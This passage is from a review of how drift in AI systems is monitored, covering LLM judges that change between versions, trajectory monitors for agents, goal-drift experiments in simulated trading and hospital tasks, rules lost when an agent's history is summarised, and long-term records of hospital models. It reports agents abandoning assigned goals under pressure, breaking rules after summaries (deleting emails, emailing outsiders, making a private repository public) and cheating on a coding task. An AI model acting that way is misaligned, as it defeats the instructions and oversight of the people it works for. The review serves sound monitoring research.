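Li's anchor alarm tracks the average gap between the judge and the human raters, so it can miss a judge that changes in other ways. For example, Zhang and Yang found that a newer version of Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score. Its average score had also moved, so Li's alarm might have gone off. But if a judge like this settled on its predecessor's average score, the average gap would not change. A team that uses the scores to pick the best proposals would still notice a difference, since 59% of the top 30% changed with the new version.

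Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. It asks three questions in order:

- Do more than half the scores fall on one value, or does the judge barely separate sound items from flawed ones? If so, the team should not use it.
- Has the ranking changed by more than it does when the same judge scores everything twice? Then the team should score the old items again or keep the old judge.
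- Have the scores only moved up or down? Then a correction based on the anchors may be enough.

Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, then kept them fixed while testing the audit on two further pairs of judges. It recommended a correction for both. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, they checked the result on a larger pool of proposals. The new judge was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on the pool, so the anchors showed the right direction but understated the size of the shift. For a pair of Google's Gemma models, the shift was 0.30 on the anchors but only 0.11 on the pool, so the anchors overstated it. Anchor sets often contain cases chosen to be clear, and a new judge may treat those differently from ordinary work.

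A judge's version number is little help in predicting which of these problems to expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges, including four successive releases of one model, MiniMax-M2. According to Zhang and Yang's summary, accuracy did not reliably improve from one release to the next. The Mistral judge still told good from bad in a set of code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly restored its range on the proposals. An anchor set therefore has to use the same kind of items and the same prompt as the live work.

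### Following an AI agent's whole trajectory

An AI agent can cause harm through steps that each look acceptable, such as reading customer records, saving a summary and then emailing the file to someone outside the company. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) call this safety drift. It happens within a single task of 2 to 25 steps, so it is much shorter than the lasting departures that concern operators of long-running systems. But the monitoring problem is similar, because no single check covers the whole sequence.

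Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules turn this record into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". They used 285 training runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to the next, separately for four types of task. The monitor uses these rates to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm if that chance is too high. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

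The monitor was tested on 72 further runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. It caught 36 of the 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge that saw one step at a time did far worse. Showing it the last three steps raised its detection rate slightly but caused more false alarms.

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
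|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| AI judge, one step at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge, last three steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Trajectory model | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flagging every communication and data-handling task (calculated) | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's violation counts. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks, but in only 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept these proportions when they set aside the test runs, so the test set should contain 36 violations and four safe runs from communication and data-handling tasks. A rule that flags all of those tasks before seeing any steps would get the same result as the monitor.

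The test therefore gives no evidence that following the trajectory improves detection. It may mainly show the value of knowing the task type, which the AI judges were not told. A better test would use tasks of one type in which about half the runs go wrong.

The labels are another weakness. Dhodapkar and Pishori labelled most steps with the same kind of rules that the monitor uses, so the monitor's score partly measures how well similar rules agree with each other. Because these rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote, an agent that removed all personal details before sending an email could still be labelled a violator.

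### Watching every decision or only the forbidden ones

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) used a simulation to compare two ways a lender could monitor its decisions. The lender could watch for forbidden decisions, or watch the whole mix of decisions for any change. The researchers work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, but the simulation used only artificial data.

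Simulated agents made 400 decisions at each step in eight categories, one of them forbidden. One monitor tracked the share of forbidden decisions. The other compared the shares of all eight categories with a fixed expected distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2, when they do not overlap. Both monitors had thresholds that gave false alarms in at most 5% of episodes without drift. The full-distribution monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before the forbidden share passed 10%, compared with 12 steps for the other monitor.

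Most of this gap comes from how the drift was constructed. For the first 70 steps, the simulation changed only the shares of the permitted categories, and forbidden decisions began to increase after that. The full-distribution monitor could react to the early changes, while the other could react only once forbidden decisions increased. If they had increased from the start, the full-distribution monitor would have had no head start and might even have been slower, because its measure also picks up random variation in the other seven categories.

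The false-alarm rate also makes the full-distribution monitor look better than it is, because the unchanged episodes contained no harmless changes, such as a new product or a new group of customers, which often set off alarms based on a fixed reference. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that the result does not show that the monitor is better in general, and that it can miss harm that leaves the shares unchanged. For example, a lender could approve as many loans as before but to the wrong applicants.

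A second simulation in the same paper shows why the choice of measurement can matter more than the choice of detector. It had 200 credit-scoring components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. One group had sparse credit records, so the estimates for it were less certain. Over time, the components became more cautious about uncertain estimates, and the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. Each component still treated applicants with the same estimated risk alike, so the checks on individual components never found a violation. A monitor of the approval gap itself would have easily detected the change.

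### Why tuned settings did not carry over

Hong tried to predict the detection threshold from a detector's settings. Within a single robot, the settings explained 78% to 97% of the variation in the threshold, but a single formula for all four robots explained only 45%. The size of the normal prediction error did not help predict the threshold either. Hopper had the smallest error of the four, but its drift had to be the fastest before a detector reacted.

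A threshold depends on how much the measurement normally varies and on how strongly a fault moves it. Operators can correct for normal variation by expressing the threshold in standard deviations. Hong's detectors did this, and the threshold hardly changed when a larger prediction model reduced the normal error. But the effect of a fault differs between systems and can only be measured by causing a fault in each one or waiting for one to occur.

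A detector's performance also depends on the model whose errors it monitors. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM, a detector that looks for a rise in a model's error rate, on one stream of data with different models. False alarms were about 238,000 observations apart with a simple probabilistic model and 1,400 apart with a decision tree. DDM had the best overall score of three detectors with the probabilistic model but the worst with the decision tree, so a published ranking may not hold for an operator who uses another model.

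A detector's settings can fail on new random data from the same source. Oda adjusted several detectors until they raised no false alarms on a set of unchanged streams. One of them, a rebuilt version of a published betting method, then raised alarms on two of five new unchanged streams. The Page–Hinkley test reached zero false alarms only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in one family of streams.

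Some evidence suggests, however, that tuning can carry over to new datasets, at least in part. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, planted changes in seven real datasets and tuned 14 detectors for each dataset using only the other six. Most detectors did better with these settings than with their defaults.

Before adding an artificial change, Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset to remove any drift it already contained. This also removed seasons, trends and runs of similar cases, which are among the main reasons that a threshold fails elsewhere. They supplied every outcome label immediately. Their detector settings might not work as well on a stream in its original order with labels that arrive months later.

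*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) considers thresholds that vary over time. This could help when normal variation changes with the season, but, like any adaptive reference, such a threshold can also adapt to a fault.

### How far a planted change can be trusted

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. If a detector misses a change that a researcher planted in clean data, it will probably miss a similar one in a deployed system, where the data are messier. Cerqueira and colleagues found that a detector that monitored only the inputs ranked first of 14 when they abruptly rearranged the inputs, and close to last when they changed only the labels. The second result agrees with the proof that such a detector cannot detect pure concept drift, so operators don't need a field trial to confirm it.

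A successful detection shows only that the method can catch the change that was planted. Li's 60 detections all involve the same replacement of one judge by another, tested on 60 random orderings of the same answers. They show that luck in the ordering played little part, but not how many of the next 60 version changes the method would catch. Most planted changes are also abrupt or last a few hundred steps. Gradual changes were harder to detect in both benchmarks, and even these were far shorter than a drift over several years.

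Planted changes are also much more common in tests than real changes are in deployment. In the agent test, more than half the runs ended in a violation. If a company ran 1,000 agent tasks a day and 1% led to a violation, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch nine or ten violations a day and raise about 117 false alarms, so only one alert in 13 would be genuine.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by planting changes in a copy of its own system. The company with the invoice agent could replay last month's invoices in their original order, add five seconds to each processing time from a random day onward, and record when the alarm goes off. It could then repeat the test with a one-second delay, a delay that grows over the month, and payments booked to the wrong account. Replaying several quiet months unchanged would show how many false alarms to expect.

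## Experiments on whether AI agents drift from their instructions

An AI agent can drift from its instructions even if nobody changes the model, because each step adds text to the model's input for the next. Researchers test for this by giving an agent a goal or rule, letting it work for a while, and comparing its later behavior with what they asked for.

### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put an agent in charge of a fictional investment fund. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. At each three-month step, the agent saw new share prices and could buy or sell. One group of shares suited the assigned goal and another suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit. Emails from investors and news reports then pushed the agent towards the competing goal. One email argued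 that the agent could help pension funds by putting profit first. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

The score for drift by action compares this run with one in which the same agent faced no pressure:

drift by action = (share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure) − (the same share under pressure)

Suppose the agent has $10 million to invest. It puts $8 million into low-emission shares without pressure and $6 million under pressure. The score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum score is 1, and a negative result counts as zero.

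Drift by inaction means keeping shares that the agent should have sold. To measure it, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission shares. If these shares still make up 30% of the portfolio at the end ($15 million of $50 million), compared with 10% in a run without the profit phase, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. An agent can get this score even if it invests all its new money correctly.

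Small scores are hard to interpret because the researchers counted negative results as zero before averaging over 20 runs. If the difference between the two shares varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04 even without drift.

The test covered two Claude 3.5 models from Anthropic and two GPT-4o models from OpenAI. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores under pressure were 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human fund manager might also respond to investors' complaints.

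Switching goals was harder for the models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift by action in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old shares. Drift by inaction was larger than drift by action across the models.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so the length of the history was probably not the main cause. When they instead filled the history with nonsense replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. They suspect that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but call the evidence suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

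### Newer models and an inherited record

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They tested Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning before each answer. The goal was profit, and the pressure came from messages about the environment. In ten runs of 30 steps per model, none of the newer models drifted beyond minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini did. Ten runs cannot rule out occasional drift, since a model that drifted in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of ten runs without drift.

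Menon and colleagues scored the agent's current holdings, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting its mistakes. For a fully invested portfolio, the score is the fraction held in the wrong group of shares, so a portfolio with 30% in that group scores 0.3.

They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal.

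In the goal-switching test, the agent had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then pursue profit. The researchers ran the test with each model acting from the start, and also with GPT-4o mini completing the switch before the newer model took over.

| Model | Low drift after its own switch (32 steps) | Recovered after takeover, pressure test | Recovered after takeover, 16-step switch | Recovered after takeover, 32-step switch |
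|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

A model "recovered" here if it consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps or, in the pressure test, consistently kept to the goal. In the 32-step takeover, the models that failed usually invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Unclear instructions can contribute to this failure. In the pressure test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its instructions stated that the budget included shares it already owned.

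The takeover results matter for systems that run for years, because their operators will probably replace the model several times and the new model may read its predecessor's records. However, every run in the pressure test continued the same record, so the ten repetitions are weak evidence of how the models would handle a different record.

Operators may also need to change the instructions of a running agent. Menon and colleagues tested whether agents follow such a change by rewriting the goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one.

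A second test was set in a hospital emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the share of possible ordering errors that the queue contains. With two insured and three uninsured patients, there are six pairs that could be in the wrong order. If one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured ones and the other two are behind them, the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

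Each condition had five runs. Most of the newer models resisted the pressure, although the standard version of Gemini and the reasoning version of Claude did not. When the models took over from GPT-4o mini in the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The inherited drift was therefore weaker than in the trading test, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The score measures only obedience, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first.

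The content of a rule can affect how reliably agents follow it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks, with comments in the code that argued against their instructions. Violations tended to increase over time. The agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but mostly followed instructions that protected either. An operator whose rule goes against what a model was trained to value should therefore keep checking that the model follows it after the first few tasks.

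### Stronger models and the problem of strategy

No one seems to have published a rerun of the trading test on the stronger models released since these tests. *CEO-Bench* (2026) had some of them run a simulated business for more than 420 days, though it was not designed to measure drift. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all finished with more cash than they started with. But Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base and lost all of it midway, and GPT-5.6 Sol gradually wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Fable 5 kept fewer customers, but still had them into the final week.

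A monitor that compared customer numbers with those of the first months would have raised an alarm for the first two. Whether they had drifted depends on what the owner wanted, since closing down could be a good way to finish with cash but a bad way to build a lasting company. Richard and colleagues note that testers have no agreed criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. The trading test avoids this by classifying every share as right or wrong beforehand, which is seldom possible in real work.

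### Rules that disappear from a summary

Compaction, or summarising an agent's older history, can remove rules without any outside pressure. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models each did nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

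No agent broke its rule when the full history was available, but agents broke it in 30% of runs after the history was summarized. This comparison uses two of the seven conditions, with 189 runs in each. After a summary, the rate was 0% for the model GLM-5.1 and 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the summary undid well over half of the rule's effect.

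The violation rate rose most for company-specific rules such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It rose by only six points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A safety test that covers only the second kind of rule could therefore miss the problem.

Chen has good evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when its context held a long, unsummarised history that included it. When a summary left the rule out, the model broke it 60% of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced the rate to zero.

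Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries, but only 13% with GLM's. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. But the agent also matters, since Claude broke the rules in only 33% of runs with the same DeepSeek summaries. Each figure comes from 15 runs.

The summaries in this test were very short, which makes them more likely to leave out rules. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Longer summaries keep more rules, but summarising repeatedly still loses some. In another of Chen's tests, violations rose from zero to 78% after four rounds of summarising.

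Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found similar results with a longer history. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before the summary, but it deleted emails in 30 of them after the summary and a message such as "continue". The follow-up message may have contributed, but the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule, compared with 2 of the 25 where it had kept it.

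Even when the rule was repeated after the summary, 13 sessions still had deletions, down from 30. Some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so the repeated rule conflicted with the agent's apparent job.

### Longer tasks and real users

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied newer models on tasks that could last for hours. In one, an agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the software's instructions for summaries specifically required keeping the user's constraints.

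Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.7 of the three rules, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase over time may come from these differences between models, because the models that summarise most often produce most of the late summaries.

Agents began cheating before the first summary, so a lost rule did not explain why they started. More frequent summaries did not measurably reduce the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. An agent can reread its files to check its progress, but it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation once a summary omits it. An operator who monitors only the quality of the finished work could therefore miss the loss.

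Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before the sessions were summarized. The summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

### Keeping the rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, is to keep the rules in a separate list that the software never summarises and inserts word for word after every summary. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The list took up about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models process), less than 0.5% of a typical history.

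Pinning the rule didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history. But a person or program first has to recognise the rule and put it into words, and users often mention rules in passing. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracts such rules from the conversation and attaches them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them.

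### Memories that change a tool's settings

A stored memory can cause the opposite problem by adding a preference where it doesn't belong. Dabas and colleagues built 105 scenarios in which an agent had to choose the settings of a professional tool. In one, the agent had to merge a large product catalogue and had a stored memory that the user skims novels. Because of that memory, it might choose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

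The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience. They measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, that share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that reflected a trait.

These are worst-case rates, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the effect fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% for GPT-5.4.

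Dabas and colleagues scanned the descriptions of 6,062 real, publicly listed tools for settings of this kind. The scanner flagged 608, or 10%. The researchers then tried to produce drift in 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, an agent made a private code repository public.

The scan therefore shows which tools are vulnerable but not how often they go wrong in use. If 6% of all the unflagged tools are vulnerable, the scan also misses about 330 vulnerable tools, compared with about 510 among the flagged ones. The estimate of 330 is very uncertain because it is based on only three cases.

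### A simulation behind a widely repeated figure

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows with several cooperating agents. Task success was 87.3% in stable workflows and 50.6% in drifting ones, a fall of 37 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms. People often cite the 42% figure as evidence that agents deteriorate over time, but it is a projection from modelled behaviour, not a measurement of real agents. Readers can easily miss this because the paper refers to observation windows of up to 18 months, which are simulated time.

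Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines 12 measures in four groups. Response consistency counts for 30%, tool use for 25%, coordination between agents for 25%, and a group that includes errors and human interventions for 20%. The baseline is the agent's first 20 interactions. An alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

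An average like this can hide a serious change. If an agent started using its tools in a completely different way while the other three groups stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and no alarm would go off. An operator would do better to also give each group its own alarm, although this would cause more false alarms.

The index also makes some of Rath's results circular. Workflows counted as drifting if their index was low, and human interventions lower the index, so it is unsurprising that drifting workflows needed more interventions.

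### From hours to years

The trading test represents seven and a half years in only 30 steps, and the agent's whole history fitted into the model's context window. The agent had one set of tools and one model at a time. An agent that actually ran for seven and a half years would go through many summaries, software updates and changes of staff. Even ten days is a long run by current research standards. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published machine learning result and turned to a human about two dozen times.

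The results on summaries are the easiest to extend to longer runs, because the loss depends more on the number of summaries than on the time. If each summary kept 81% of the instructions, as in the real programming sessions, 12% would be left after ten. Even at 98%, half would be gone after 34 summaries, and fewer than one in a thousand would survive a year of daily ones. These estimates are rough, because they assume that every summary is equally risky and that nobody repeats the instructions. But they suggest that better summaries alone won't be enough for an agent that runs for years.

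There is less basis for extending the results on pressure, because drift might build up, level off or appear almost immediately. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 57 real sessions, mostly programming work, the longest of which had thousands of steps. They measured whether models kept the reserved manner of an assistant, for example by declining to name a favourite programming language. This manner weakened noticeably in 17 of 23 models, but the change was often present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. This is only weak evidence about obedience, because a model can change its manner without breaking a rule.

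An outside monitor could detect most of the changes in these experiments if it had the right records:

| Change | Where a monitor could see it | Why an ordinary check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the wrong shares | Record of trades | Each trade is valid |
| Failing to sell old shares | Current holdings | There is no action to inspect |
| Losing a rule | Text of the summary | The work may be as good as before |
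| A memory changing a setting | Values sent to the tool | The agent uses the right tool with a permitted value |
| A change in manner | Answers to test questions | The task continues normally |

A rule missing from the agent's summary is the only kind of drift that a monitor can catch before the agent does anything wrong. The monitor can compare each summary with a written list of rules and stop the agent if one is missing.

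Test questions could interfere with an agent's work if they became part of its history. Ding and colleagues avoided this by copying the session, questioning the copy and then deleting the copy. An operator could ask a copy about its goal in the same way. In the trading test, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal when Arike and colleagues asked them at the end. But a correct answer would not prove that an agent was still following its goal, because several of the newer models identified the right goal and still kept the wrong shares.

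## Long-term records of deployed learning systems

Experiments on AI agents cover hours or days of work. Records that span years exist mainly for simpler learning systems, such as models that estimate a patient's risk or outline an organ on a scan. Most of these records come from hospitals, which often store both a model's predictions and what later happened to the patient.

### Ageing tests on stored data

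Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how models decline across several industries. They tested four common types of model on each of 32 datasets, which covered weather in Basel, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays at US airports and share prices. In 91% of the 128 combinations, the predictions got worse as the model aged.

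The test imitates a deployment. It picks a random date, trains a model on the year before that date, and tests it on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. Vela and colleagues ran 20,000 of these simulated deployments and calculated

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training

A relative error of 2 means the error has doubled, but how much this matters depends on the initial error. The models initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the outcome's total variation stays the same, doubling the error reduces the share explained from 90% to 80%, or from 70% to 40%.

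Some models declined gradually; their error rose at most linearly and occasionally fell. Others stayed accurate for a long time, then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to degrade after a year of accurate predictions, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed, but the gap between the better and worse deployments widened, which monitoring the average would not detect.

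The whole test ran on stored data, so none of these models was in use while it aged. The paper also gives no cut-off for how large an increase counted as degradation. The choice of models may explain part of the 91%. One of the four model types, the random forest, predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict a value higher than any it was trained on. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices, which can rise above anything in the training year. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, warns against reading the 91% as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

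### Four hospital systems after launch

Studies of medical models have long suggested that two kinds of accuracy, discrimination and calibration, can change separately. Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to higher-risk cases. Calibration is the match between stated risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination stayed stable while calibration got worse.

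In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) looked for the same pattern in the records of four AI systems that doctors were using at one large healthcare organisation. Each system's records covered 18 to 24 months of use, and together the systems made about 1.8 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

The measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking. For calibration, Kopanitsa used the slope and intercept of a line that relates observed to stated risk:

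log-odds of observed risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of stated risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

| What the system predicts | AUC at validation | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
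| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The intensive care system ended with a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the two together, a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an observed risk of about 65%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. A ward that treats every patient above a fixed predicted risk would therefore treat a different group from the one it intended, although the ranking of patients had changed much less.

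In the first six months, this system's slope fell by more than sampling error could readily explain, but its AUC did not. The sepsis system was similar. The scan-based system, however, had the smallest change in slope and the largest fall in AUC, so a hospital that checked only calibration would have underestimated its decline.

Kopanitsa repeated the comparison with other definitions of the early period. On average across the systems, the slope was 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months, 0.11 over the first six and 0.14 over the first nine. These figures fit a drop of 0.05 at launch followed by a decline of 0.02 a month. Part of the gap may not be drift, because validation uses stored records, which are often more complete than the data available at the time of a live prediction. The decline also seems to have slowed. At 0.02 a month, the average for the later period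 would have been roughly 0.3 below validation, but it was 0.23 below.

### Why missing and late data gave earlier warning

A hospital learns within 1 to 3 days whether a patient went to intensive care, but it waits 3 to 14 days for a sepsis label and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed outpatient diagnosis. Missing inputs are visible immediately, because the software can record which expected inputs are absent and how old the others are when it makes a prediction.

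Missing data can also make a prediction wrong. If a seriously ill patient's blood test is still in the laboratory and the model fills the gap with a typical value, the patient will look healthier than they are. In the intensive care and sepsis systems, the inputs that went missing more often were mostly of this kind: recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed.

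Kopanitsa compared two sets of indicators month by month. Missing inputs, delays and changes in which inputs were available explained 21% to 28% of the variation in the calibration slope, depending on which system the analysis left out. Indicators of the patient population, such as age and how common the outcome was, explained 5% to 7%, so a hospital that monitored only its patient mix would probably have noticed little of the change in calibration.

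The evidence that data problems give early warning of calibration loss is weaker than the evidence that the two are connected. Kopanitsa writes that the data problems came before or alongside the loss of calibration, but gives no typical lead time and did not test an alarm, so there is no false-alarm rate. The link between missing inputs and calibration loss was strongest in the intensive care and sepsis systems, where labels arrive soonest. It was only about half as strong in the two systems with the longest waits for labels, where an early warning would help most. For the scan-based system, a change in which inputs were available was a better indicator than missing inputs.

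Some of the apparent decline may come from successful treatment, as with the heart attack model described earlier. The intensive care and sepsis systems prompt staff to act, and their calibration changed most. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem but did not adjust for it.

### Seventeen algorithms at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, set up a team in 2019 to deploy its own radiology algorithms. The team began systematic monitoring only in the spring of 2024. Until then, it often learned of missing results from radiologists' complaints. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme, which now covers 17 algorithms and more than 10,000 runs a week.

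In daily monitoring, software emails the technical staff when a run fails or uses too much memory, and the people who review the algorithms' output file tickets about errors they notice. Once a week, the team looks at how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the images and patients have changed. An alert also goes off when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in depth, asks its users for feedback and looks for patterns in the failures.

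The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped because technologists had changed the text label on a type of MRI scan and the software that sends scans to the algorithm no longer recognised it. Staff ran the algorithm by hand until the team had updated the software's rules. A change to the hospital's technical systems had cut off the other algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. The team retired it because another model could already do the job.

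Each algorithm had to be counted separately because the total would not have shown that two had stopped. Those two had averaged about 30 runs a week each, whereas one algorithm, which measures body composition, accounts for nearly four fifths of all runs. Even with separate counts, a week without runs is weak evidence that one of the least used algorithms has stopped. If an algorithm averages three runs a week and the requests are independent, about one week in 20 will have no runs by chance.

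The team sets the limits on its control charts in two ways. Limits for counts come from data before the current calendar year, so they can follow changes in the number of scans. Limits for image settings and patient characteristics come from the data used to develop the algorithm, and the team may update them once the algorithm has performed adequately on the new images or patients. This division is sensible because an unfamiliar image may cause a fault, whereas a rise in scans is not itself a fault. However, as with a rolling window, count limits that are updated each year could shift along with a slow decline in an algorithm's use, so the chart might not flag it.

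An unusual count can come from user error rather than a problem with the algorithm. Interactions with the body composition results once rose far above their limit because a new user was accepting those results by mistake while looking for another algorithm's. The team improved its training material in response.

A fault that took longer to explain affected an algorithm that outlines arteries in the neck and brain. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, which took a median of 44 minutes instead of 19. Each ticket seemed to describe a different problem. The annual review for 2024 found that most failures came from the large images and thin slices that a new type of CT scanner often produced. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of the year while the running average stayed below 5%.

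The team then stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than half a millimetre, and began work on a new model. Excluding these scans saved time, because the failing runs often lasted more than an hour. It also lowers the failure rate without improving the algorithm, so the chart should also show the number of excluded scans.

Cook and colleagues show that simple counts can reveal broken connections, but they offer little evidence about whether the algorithms' answers have become less accurate over the years. They save people's corrections for only three algorithms, and report neither a trend in those corrections nor the number of false alerts.

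### Comparing an old model with a new one

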